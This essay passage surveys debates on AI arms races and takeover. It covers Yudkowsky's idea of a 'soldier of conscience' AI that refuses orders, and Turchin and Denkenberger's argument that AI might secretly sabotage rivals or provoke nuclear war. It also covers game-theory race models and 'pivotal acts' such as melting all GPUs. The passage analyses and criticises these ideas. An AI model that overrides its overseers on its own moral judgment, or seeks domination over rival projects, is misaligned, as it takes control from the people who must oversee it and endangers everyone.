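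Leitl answered that the same policy would apply to anyone close to making grey goo, which meant that it threatened his own field. He also wanted people to settle beyond the Earth so that one accident could not kill everyone, though he admitted this would not protect against a superintelligence. When he said he was more interested in molecular circuitry than in campaigning for controls on AI, Yudkowsky asked whether he had not just said that laboratories doing that work should be bombed.

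Yudkowsky also objected that Leitl's rule would let anyone kill people who worked on a technology they distrusted. Under that rule, opponents of genetically modified crops could bomb Monsanto, and Yudkowsky could kill Leitl for slowing down AI. Leitl replied, fairly, that the crops could not threaten all of humanity. He accepted that the rule applied to him too, and said the practical question was whether an attacker could get past the guards. He had once worked in an animal research facility and decided the risk of attack was worth taking.

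But he never settled who would decide that a laboratory had crossed the line. People who disagree about the danger will draw the line in different places, and each will think the others are threatening the world. This objection is stronger against private violence than against force under a treaty, which people can foresee and avoid. The much later essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* relies on this distinction. Governments that planned to sabotage each other's AI projects in the 2020s would again face the question of who decides.

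### Finney's list and Samantha Atkins's objection

The programmer Hal Finney listed what Leitl had to assume about a self-improving AI produced by evolution: that the process would work, that the AI would not get stuck on the way to superintelligence, that it would want to wipe out humanity, that it would succeed, and that humanity's end would be a bad thing.

Finney had doubts about every item. AI researchers had tried for decades to reach human-level intelligence and failed. A smarter mind would also be more complex, so each improvement might eventually make the next harder to find. An AI might keep people because they were useful. It would also start without a body, and in many historical cases the more intelligent side did not win. Leitl's best reply, on the first item, was that evolution is "dirt stupid" and yet produced people, so engineers might not need to understand intelligence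 to create it.

Finney's list lowers the estimated probability of disaster, but that alone does not refute Leitl's arithmetic. If each of the four factual assumptions has a 10 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is one in 10,000. With six billion people, that means 600,000 expected deaths, many more than a strike would cause. Each chance would have to be closer to 1 per cent before a strike on the laboratory could be expected to kill more people than it saved. Finney's list is a stronger answer to Leitl's demand for a convincing threat. He wrote that a person has to be "awfully sure" to take such final action on a forecast with so many uncertain steps.

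In his last item, Finney suggested that replacing humanity with a far more aware and intelligent form of life might not be entirely evil. Samantha Atkins rejected this completely. She wanted people to transform themselves, and called an outcome that ended humanity instead "as bad as it gets". Hanson was closer to Finney, writing that if one thing must die for another to be born, it is not obvious which to prefer. Leitl could not have persuaded someone with Finney's view by proving that the AI was dangerous, because they disagreed about whether humanity's replacement would be a loss.

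Samantha Atkins also opposed Leitl's plan, although she shared his aim of keeping people alive. Leitl said he wanted only to cull the most dangerous lines of research, by force, for a limited period. Atkins replied that culling without a shared idea of the future, and without popular support, was dangerous in itself. She doubted that anyone could say when the dangerous period would end. She would try positive means first, including making research open enough for others to notice a dangerous project early. When Leitl proposed identifying brilliant but disturbed people and locking them up, she answered that healthy people also make disastrous decisions.

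Her doubt about the time limit was well founded. In Leitl's plan the restrictions would end once most people had uploaded (copied their minds into computers). Nobody knew how to do that, so the restrictions could have lasted for generations. Finney also asked why people should be free to enhance themselves after most others had uploaded but not before. Her preference for openness is harder to judge, because openness would help outsiders spot a dangerous project but could also help careless people copy one.

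In October Leitl set out a milder version of his plan. He wanted no regulation of AI until the field neared a threshold of danger, which he did not expect for two or three decades. He also warned that too much enforcement would provoke rebellion. Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, asked whether the government would watch every line of code every hacker typed. Leitl answered that powerful hardware was a bottleneck too, and that below a certain level of computing power even the best software could not pass the human level.

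Leitl closed by asking the institute to reconsider whether it would really get what it was trying to build, a request Brian Atkins quoted in his reply. Yudkowsky said that his team would watch how the AI's goals behaved before taking the final step, and would go ahead if the AI had, without help, kept its Friendliness through at least one major change in its own thinking. That test would reassure the team more than anyone else, since outsiders would not see the results. It also assumes that an AI with other goals would reveal them while it was still weak enough to stop.

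### "Military Friendly AI"

In 2002 the discussion turned from attacks on an AI project to military ownership of one. Stephen Reed worked at Cycorp, a company in Texas that was trying to give computers common sense by writing down everyday knowledge in formal logic. Its system, Cyc, held more than a million facts. In May Reed told the SL4 mailing list, where supporters of the Singularity Institute discussed superhuman AI, that Cycorp was working on three DARPA projects. In one, it supplied the vocabulary for software that looked for connections in material about terrorism. A strategic military facility was already using Cycorp's first product, which searched for ways an enemy could break into a computer network.

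*Story of Cyc*, a copy of a *Technology Review* article, describes a demonstration for the Defense Department in 2000. When the programmer typed "anthrax", Cyc prompted him to choose between the heavy-metal band, the bacterium and the disease. Reed hoped that Cyc could eventually describe and then extend its own behaviour until it became a seed AI. He admitted that Cyc still lacked reinforcement learning, goals of its own and the ability to change its own code.

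On 27 June, Yudkowsky (2002) replied to Reed in *Military Friendly AI* that he would have liked to call military development too dangerous to consider, but could find nothing in his theory to support that. He did not intend to do such work himself.

Yudkowsky's first premise was that combat does not by itself corrupt a Friendly AI. Killing for seemingly good reasons may corrupt people, but he saw no reason why it should affect an AI in the same way. He thought a researcher who could work for the military in good conscience could build a Friendly AI that advised a commander or even controlled a weapon, as long as the researcher was honest with it. An AI that had fought in an unjust war while young should say "Oops" and get over it when it grew up. He thought an AI's morality could survive even if its maker told it that the war was unjust and that it must fight anyway to keep the funding. He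 conceded that a researcher who tried this might break down, or might not be fit to build an AI at all.

Yudkowsky thought a researcher could permanently damage the AI by telling it things the researcher did not believe, or by feeding bad material into the part of the system that corrected its moral mistakes. He thought military commanders might do both, because they would want a docile tool. If an AI refused to fight in a particular war, they would probably overrule it at first, and might then invent justifications for the war. If those failed, they might alter the AI directly to make it obey, which he said would "definitely break" the development of Friendliness.

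Yudkowsky compared this with a commercial case in which the institute sold a small AI for choosing advertisements and a customer complained that it would not place cigarette advertisements. The institute would refund the money and celebrate, because the AI would have found a flaw in its programmers' moral arguments. An ordinary company would call this a bug and fix it. He therefore said that the danger could arise wherever the developers answered to someone who cared more about another goal than about the AI's moral development, not only in armies.

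To explain the difference between a mind and a weapon, Yudkowsky imagined two copies of one Friendly AI fighting on opposite sides of a war. The copies begin with the same values and the same way of reasoning, and differ only in what they have learned since. If they can communicate, they can share their evidence. Yudkowsky cited Hanson's work on why fully rational agents who know each other to be honest cannot "agree to disagree". The copies should therefore reach the same view of which side, if either, is in the right, and Yudkowsky strongly suspected that at least one would stop fighting, which a rifle cannot choose to do.

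Yudkowsky concluded that a Friendly AI could be a soldier of conscience, who would die before fighting for the wrong side, but not a weapon, which works for whoever holds it. He did not know whether anyone could write this into a DARPA grant or explain it to a general. If someone who knew the military said no, he would take that as a strong reason not to build a seed AI with weapons money. American law gives some reason to expect that answer. It protects a soldier who refuses a plainly unlawful order but does not excuse one who objects only to a particular war, and Yudkowsky's AI would have to be free to make that objection.

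The post is also hard to reconcile with his example from the year before, in which a Friendly AI working in nanotechnology refused to work on weapons. The two could both hold if an AI would rely on its programmers' judgment while young and on its own once mature. An army that paid for the young AI could then expect to lose its services just as they became most valuable.

### What depended on the design

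Some of these premises depend on the particular design Yudkowsky had in mind in 2002. Others are about the people in charge and would apply to almost any AI that could refuse an order.

| Premise | What it assumes about the machine | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Combat does not corrupt the AI | Its values change through reasons and evidence, not through rewards for its actions | Rewards for successful attacks may change what it values |
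| It will later recognise an unjust war as a mistake | It has a working mechanism for correcting its own morals | The mistake may become permanent |
| Two copies in contact will not both keep fighting | Both share evidence honestly and can refuse orders | Each may go on serving its own side |
| Commanders may suppress its moral growth | It can raise moral objections | There is no moral growth to suppress |
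| A commercial owner may do the same | The same | The same |

The assumption about rewards is probably the most important. Developers now train leading AI models partly by reinforcement, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. If a developer trained a model to fight in this way, the training might change its values. Companies also run many copies of one model for competing customers, and each copy ordinarily works for its own customer. This gives little support to the idea that copies of the same system would take the same side in a war, although commercial competition does not test how they would behave in one.

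Yudkowsky soon became more cautious. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he later recounted realising in late 2002 how badly he had misjudged the AI designs he proposed in 1997. In May 2003 he wrote that a young Friendly AI should not be "meddling in the real world at all", but that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own. He also acknowledged that *Creating Friendly AI*, the theory behind the 2002 post, was incomplete, so he had been relying on a mechanism for moral correction that he could not yet fully specify.

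### Hibbard's charge that the institute ignored politics

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the institute should focus on the organisations that would own the most powerful AIs rather than on researchers. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that these organisations would decide what the AIs valued, whatever the researchers wanted. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He expected the most dangerous AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Governments might also seize important research and forbid its publication, as he said they had done with cryptography in the 1970s. He wanted a public movement strong enough to win regulation, and an agency to monitor AI development.

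Hibbard also objected that the institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a wealthy owner could interpret them to suit itself. This makes Yudkowsky's point about docile tools more serious, because a general could get an obedient machine without breaking the theory's rules if those rules let the general's own programmers decide what counts as a mistake.

Yudkowsky replied that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity. He thought people who tried to build an AI for profit or military power would not understand the problem well enough to succeed, and would probably destroy the world by accident. He also rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making: that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, that their power is proportional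 to their hardware, that they would improve gradually with no decisive first AI, that giving them any chosen morality is easy, that officials could inspect the result, and that the public had something at stake worth voting on.

Hibbard's forecast about computers has proved more accurate than Joy's picture of small groups needing only knowledge, or Yudkowsky's of a small team with the right theory. The companies with the strongest AI systems in 2026 train and run them in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Yudkowsky's doubt that officials could tell from an AI's design whether its morals were safe was better founded, since even the AI's developers cannot yet do that reliably.

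Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the debate, thought the main disagreement was about speed. Some people expected a "hard takeoff", in which one AI with a radically better design improves itself very quickly, while others expected a "soft takeoff", in which true AI arrives gradually. In a hard takeoff, the builders' skill could matter more than any regulator, because there would be no time to correct a mistake. In a soft takeoff, owners and governments would have years to make the machines serve their own purposes. But Hibbard's warning about seizure applies in both cases, since a government could take over a project before its takeoff began. Yudkowsky answered that the institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale at any price, which doesn't address seizure.

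The two sides also disagreed about whether to trust the public. Samantha Atkins, who in 2000 had wanted popular support for any culling of research, now wrote that most Americans believed in demons and barely understood simple algebra, and that trusting them with such a decision made little sense. Hibbard called this contempt, and said that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people cause misery when they gain power. He also used the weapons comparison, but as a model for safeguards. He proposed that the people who teach young AIs should be well-adjusted, work under public monitoring and pass the same kind of screening as people who control major weapons.

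### Goertzel among the officers

The World of Weird Things blog post *so much for the three laws of robotics…* (2009) argued that friendliness was not the main concern of AI's backers, because defence agencies funded much of the research and AI's most likely use was in war. According to the post, developers build software for a specific task, and whoever can afford to start the work chooses that task. This is Hibbard's argument with defence agencies as the likely owners. It is a reasonable guess about military projects but a weaker one about general-purpose systems, which have many paying users outside the armed forces.

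The same month, Goertzel described a talk he had given to an audience that was perhaps half uniformed officers. In 2000 he had told the SL4 list that he worried less about AIs turning evil on their own than about evil people using them. In *Dialoguing with the US Military on the Ethics of Battlebots*, Goertzel (2009) now thought that military force could be good if it helped bring about a positive Singularity, although as a child he had marched against the Vietnam War with his parents.

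One speaker at the event proposed an international ban on machines that make lethal decisions, partly to prevent an arms race. Goertzel said nobody could enforce it. He argued that a treaty might forbid robots from deciding to kill but still let them enter situations where killing was the only rational choice. He also argued that rival countries would refuse to open their robots' software for inspection, so no one could check whether a person had made the decision to kill.

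The officers worried that if the United States held back, others would pull ahead. They were interested in Goertzel's report that Chinese AI researchers were enthusiastic and well funded. He sensed that the officers had little fear of China itself and were more concerned that it might pass its technology to hostile groups. This is one visitor's impression of one meeting, so it is poor evidence of American policy. But their reasoning was typical of a security dilemma, and it did not depend on believing that anyone was planning an attack.

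A fighter pilot told Goertzel that pilots had to memorise hundreds of rules of engagement before a flight and, because nobody could recall them all in the air, relied partly on intuition. The pilot concluded that an AI could not make such judgments. Goertzel thought an AI might combine a perfect memory for the rules with judgment learned from experience, and so behave more ethically than a person. He had seen the difficulty himself in a simulation for a military agency, where soldiers who followed official doctrine did not act much like real ones. The pilot's story also suggests that armed forces already tolerate some independent judgment about how to fight, but Yudkowsky's soldier of conscience would need the freedom to decide whether to fight at all.

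Goertzel was still uneasy about superintelligent fighting machines. He hoped that he and others could create a benevolent AI more intelligent than people before such machines became widespread, and said that he and his colleagues were working on it. His objection to the ban also applies to this plan, because a country that could not inspect a rival's robots would be no better able to check that Goertzel's AI was benevolent.

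## The case for a careful project arriving first, and models of the race

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both hoped to build a benevolent AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. Their plans rested on roughly the same argument:

1. Somebody will build an AI far more capable than people, whatever any one project decides.
2. The first project to build one will gain a decisive strategic advantage, so its choices will settle what happens to everyone else.
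3. Builders differ in how careful they are, and a careful builder is less likely to cause a disaster.
4. Careful people should therefore try to build it first.

Many physicists used the same reasoning when they joined the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb before Hitler could.

The conclusion also assumes, though supporters often don't say so, that careful people can win a race without becoming less careful. It matters too who decides which builders are careful, since almost every team will think it is. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a post from about 2012 on the discussion site LessWrong, listed as an open question how anyone could be sure that a Friendly AI team would be altruistic.

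### How far ahead one project could get

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". He used the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a dominant AI, such as the one in Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton but might choose not to.

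Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. As the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to survive every counter-attack. It is unclear whether the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 was a decisive advantage. The United States might have been able to destroy Soviet cities faster than the Soviet Union could recover, but it had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory and army.

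Robin Hanson debated the subject with Yudkowsky at length in 2008 and doubted that one project would pull far ahead. He thought that a capable mind, like a capable economy, consists mostly of many separate skills and tools, so no single discovery would be enough. Discoveries also leak, because staff change jobs and rivals copy products. To grow quickly, a project has to trade with others, who then grow too. Hanson also looked at earlier jumps in the rate of economic growth. Britain industrialised first and became very powerful, but other countries copied its methods and it never ruled them all.

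A small project would have to grow very quickly to gain a decisive advantage. If it started with a millionth of the world's productive capacity, it would have to double that capacity about 20 times to match everyone else. To do that within a year, it would have to double every 18 days while preventing others from learning how.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the human brain. Its design differs from that of a chimpanzee's brain in fairly modest ways, yet those differences gave humans control of the planet, and chimpanzees could not copy or buy them. An AI that redesigned itself might gain a similar lead. So far the history of language models fits Hanson's account better, since several companies have built systems of similar ability within months of each other. But Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that redesigns itself without human help, and none of these systems has done that yet.

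A lead in time matters only if capability grows quickly. A project two weeks ahead of its rival is four times as capable if capability doubles every week, but only about 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every month. More competitors also tend to shorten the lead. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within one year, the typical gap between the first and the second would be about eight hours. They acknowledge that most AI teams are not trying to build a general intelligence, so the real gap would probably be longer.

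### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. It assumes that the first AI would be so powerful that only the winner's precautions would matter. The model has five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | Two or more |
| c | A team's capability, drawn at random | Anywhere from 0 to µ, all values equally likely |
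| s | The level of safety the team chooses | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with risk-taking | Above 0 |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e.

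Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it has added ε to the risk, for an average loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

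When each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks than stronger ones.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the best two matters. If the gap is Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Any higher level would let the second team overtake it by cutting its own safety.

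### A race between two teams

For example, two teams might have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, with µ = 1 and the highest enmity the model allows (e = 1).

If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so the stronger team wins, with a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the weaker team chooses 0.3. The stronger team wins again, but the risk rises to 60 per cent.

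If the teams know both capabilities, the weaker team is willing to drop all its precautions, which gives it a score of 0.6. The stronger team can match that only by cutting its own safety to 0.2. It then wins narrowly, with a risk of 80 per cent.

Knowledge has the opposite effect when the teams are far apart in capability. The table gives the risk of disaster for this pair, for a pair with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and on average over all possible pairs.

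| What the teams know | 0.8 against 0.6 | 0.9 against 0.1 | Average, e = 1 | Average, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 60% | 55% | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 20% | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that ignorance was safest. They thought AI teams in 2013 were close to that condition, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies that can compare their systems on public tests know much more about each other.

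The last column shows that halving the enmity between rivals lowers the risk in every case. At that lower level, it is also safer for them to know both sides' capabilities than only their own. The 2013 paper therefore suggests that sharing information is not always dangerous, and could help if the rivals are friendly enough and cutting precautions greatly speeds up their work.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams, µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk rises to 80 per cent if they know nothing and to 83 per cent in the other two cases. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers it from 1.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

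The paper recommends building trust between teams, merging them, and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. One commenter on *AI Risk and Opportunity* wanted military AI development to take priority over commercial and academic work. In the model, this would help if it reduced the number of teams. But rival armed forces probably mind each other's success more than rival companies do, and the added enmity could cancel the gain.

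### What the model implies for a careful project

The model gives limited support to the case for arriving first. A careful project that joins a race adds another team, which in most conditions raises the risk. A team with no competitors would choose total safety, so the arrival of a second team can make a safe project dangerous.

A careful team may even do more good by losing. Suppose the team with capability 0.8 publicly commits to a safety of 0.9, and its rival, with capability 0.6, believes it. The careful team's score is now −0.1, which the rival can beat with a safety of almost 0.7. The risk of disaster is then just over 30 per cent instead of 80. The careful team would hate this result if it thought a rival's success as bad as a disaster, but everyone else would be much safer.

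Supporters of the argument can reply that the model leaves out what they care about most, which is how much teams differ in their understanding of the danger. In the model, all teams understand it equally well and take risks only to win. The ignorant teams that Yudkowsky feared would take few precautions even without competition, so slowing down would not make them careful. The argument for arriving first is therefore stronger against ignorant rivals than against rivals who understand the danger but fear losing.

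### Luck and later models

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and a higher score improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. If k is a state's score, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

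exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures decisiveness, or how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives about a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 10, and more than 99 per cent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model.

The finding about information changes when luck matters a lot. States that know each other's capability then take fewer risks than states that know only their own. In one simulation with high enmity, this held until m reached 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Above that, states that knew they were close in capability cut their precautions so sharply that mutual knowledge became riskier than knowing only one's own capability. Complete ignorance was never riskier than knowing only one's own capability.

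More decisive races were usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from each precaution it drops. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think races become more decisive as the goal becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they pressed ahead. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have hurried the work anyway.

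In the 2023 model, the loser's work can also cause a disaster, for instance during a test. Each state chooses half as much safety as before if the winner's and the loser's precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its capability. Each state's own precautions protect it less, because the other's carelessness can still cause a disaster.

In another version, Emery-Xu and his co-authors assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. It remains somewhat more careful than its opponent, but the race reduces the difference in caution that was supposed to justify trying to arrive first.

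A long lead may not solve the problem either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version as finding that a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals and raises it between bitter ones. Pulling ahead is therefore least likely to make everyone safer when a project believes its rivals are dangerous enemies.

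The leader might instead offer the other side something in return for staying out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing, because each side loses something by breaking it.

These models can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but they don't measure the danger from AI, because nobody knows the values of µ or m for a race to build it. The percentages in the worked example come from numbers chosen for convenience. All the models also assume that the winner gains something large at one moment. If Hanson is right and several projects advance together, there may be no such winner, and accidents at any of the projects would matter.

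### Turchin and Denkenberger on militarisation

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that even if a careful project wins the race, its well-meant AI may turn into a military one. Bostrom and others had claimed that AIs with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources. Turchin and Denkenberger build on this claim by adding military power to the list.

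An AI with an unlimited goal, such as making as many people happy as possible, or a goal that covers the whole Earth can face opposition from people and other machines. Its makers might switch it off, states might attack it, and other teams might build an AI with different aims. An AI that wants to protect everyone also has to reach people in countries that refuse its help. An AI with such a goal therefore needs the means to defeat its opponents. If it refuses to develop these means, it may lose to an AI that does.

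Their argument has three main premises: the AI's goals are broad or long-lasting enough to bring it into conflict with others, it has rivals or expects to have them, and it does not become overwhelmingly superior too quickly. An AI that was vastly ahead could disarm everyone with little violence, but one that was only slightly ahead would be short of time and might choose crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war. If its makers had taught it to weigh lives against each other, it might kill some people to save many more, by the same kind of calculation that Leitl made about bombing laboratories.

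Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation broadly, as making instruments that can kill opponents or change their will without negotiation, combined with a strategy for global domination. By this definition, an AI that secretly erased a rival team's hard drives would be acting militarily, even if no one was hurt. Such a broad definition makes their conclusion easier to reach. They defend the definition by pointing out that the victims would still lose control of their future, and that a state whose weapons an AI had disabled would surely call that an act of war.

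The premise about goals is the easiest to avoid. A developer could build an AI to do limited jobs and stop, or to accept its owners' lawful decisions. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI that did not seek domination would probably have little effect on world events. But many inventions have changed the world without any such goal, and a limited AI could too.

Trade could also weaken the drive. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whom Turchin and Denkenberger quote, predicted that rational agents will trade as long as they gain more from it than from force. An AI among rivals of similar strength might expect to lose too much in a war. Turchin and Denkenberger expect such AIs to arm anyway, as states do in the security dilemma, because none could be sure that the others were honest, and a machine can fake the program it shows to others.

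A wise AI might choose not to arm itself because it foresaw that doing so would distort its values. Turchin and Denkenberger think this restraint would work only if the AI had no rivals. In 1945, Manhattan Project scientists predicted a nuclear arms race, but the prediction did not prevent it. Turchin and Denkenberger also fear that a militarised AI would never return to its original purpose, because it could always imagine another enemy. They compare such an AI to the Soviet Union, which spent heavily on arms while claiming to exist for its workers.

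Turchin and Denkenberger also question whether a careful project can win. If most teams hesitate to switch on a self-improving AI, the first to do so will probably be unusually fond of risk or power. They think a military project would have a further advantage, because an AI that helps its makers gain power does not have to escape from them first, and officers are more likely than mathematicians to want that help. Their evidence is mostly analogies with religions, communism and the Cold War, which show how a benevolent project could become a military one but not that it must. As alternatives, they propose a worldwide ban, an internationally controlled AI that prevents dangerous ones, a large number of AIs that balance each other, or AIs designed not to form new subgoals.

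### Whether there is a race at all

A project can also start racing against a competitor that does not exist. In the two-team example, a team with no competitor that wrongly believed it had an equal one would needlessly halve its precautions and accept a 50 per cent risk of disaster. Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that American scientists and analysts in effect made this mistake twice within twenty years.

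The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years because he feared what people would do with it. After German scientists split the uranium atom, he expected Germany to lead in developing a bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort, and Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941.

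By June 1942 Germany had decided against a full-scale atomic bomb programme. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the programme needed materials and people that the arms industry wanted for other work. The Americans did not know this. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project after learning late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. According to Belfield, he was the only scientist who resigned for that reason, and officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why.

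Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked secret papers on the Vietnam War, joined RAND as a young analyst in the summer of 1958. In secret estimates, the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands in the 1960s. Ellsberg and his colleagues feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most American bombers on the ground and then attack or blackmail the United States. He worked seventy-hour weeks and did not join RAND's generous pension plan, because he doubted he would live to collect a pension.

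According to Ellsberg, a new intelligence estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the Americans would give up if they believed they were far behind. Instead the Americans sped up, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000 missiles.

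| | Szilárd | Ellsberg |
|---|---|---|
| Feared rival | Nazi Germany | The Soviet Union |
| Belief | Germany would probably build an atomic bomb first | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles |
| Fact | Germany gave up a full-scale effort in 1942 | The Soviet Union had four in 1961 |
| After the truth came out | One scientist resigned and the work went on | The build-up continued |

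The cases differ more than the table suggests. Szilárd's letter and Roosevelt's approval both came before the German decision of 1942, so Szilárd's fear became false only while the project was under way. Ellsberg's belief was false from the start, and the Army and the Navy had disputed the figures, but officials sidelined their objections.

Readers of Belfield's essay objected that it relied on hindsight, arguing that the scientists were right to act if there was a real chance that Hitler would get the bomb first. Belfield agreed that the decisions were defensible at the time. Another reader pointed out that he had chosen two cases that supported his view. Belfield replied that he was offering a warning and had not tried to find out whether people overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them. The essay does mention one case of underestimation, in which American experts expected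 the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build a bomb and it took four. The cases show that able people with secret information can be wrong about a race, but they don't show how often this happens.

Belfield worried that people concerned about AI safety might one day support a sprint because an opponent seemed to have more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving first. The 2013 model can be used to check that threshold. Suppose a team is unsure whether it has a competitor, and any competitor would be equally unsure and just as hostile. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, total safety is still the best choice unless the competitor is more than two-thirds likely to exist, and therefore more than one-third likely to finish first. If capability matters only a tenth as much (µ = 0.1), the one-third threshold falls to about one in twenty. A 10 per cent threshold could therefore be far too low or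 somewhat too high, depending on how much speed a team gains by cutting precautions.

Belfield advised looking for evidence of a race before joining one. Observers can watch whether leading researchers stop publishing, where large amounts of computing power go, and what governments spend. Competition in commercial AI is fairly easy to see because companies sell their systems, but a secret state project is harder to judge. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that even within one government, military planners, intelligence analysts and scientists may understand the same uncertainty differently.

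Like the bomb project, the missile build-up outlasted the fear that started it, because by then it had staff, budgets and political supporters. People who start a careful AI project to beat a dangerous rival could decide in advance what evidence would make them stop and who would judge it.

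## Plans to stop rival AI projects by force, and the objections

Even if a careful project builds a safe AI first, its rivals still have their staff and computers, and one of them may soon build an unsafe AI. Some people concluded that the winner would have to use its AI to stop the others, by force if necessary. A project with that plan resembles a weapons programme in purpose, even if a private company with no military connections runs it, because its builders want a machine that can overpower people who never agreed to its use.

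### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky called a step of this kind a pivotal act. His entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia, defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Until late 2021, "pivotal" could also describe a disaster, but researchers then restricted it to good events that secure a win or make one far more likely.

The definition of a pivotal act is strict because Yudkowsky expected people to stretch it to cover whatever research they already wanted to do. Curing cancer doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't change the danger from AI. He compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck until a red ace (a good superintelligence) or a black ace (a fatal one) turns up. A card that changed the share of red aces from 10 per cent to 90 would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 per cent to 51 would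 be highly desirable but not pivotal.

A pivotal act does not have to coerce anyone. In one example on Arbital, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each copy about 27 years to work on alignment in a single day. Another example is making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive. But Yudkowsky also listed preventing all hostile superintelligences, with only "acceptable amounts of collateral damage", and most of the later argument was about that example.

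According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term "pivotal act" spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. The series began with a discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky, which Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. The wiki page *Pivotal act* quotes an example from it: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips companies use to train most advanced AI.

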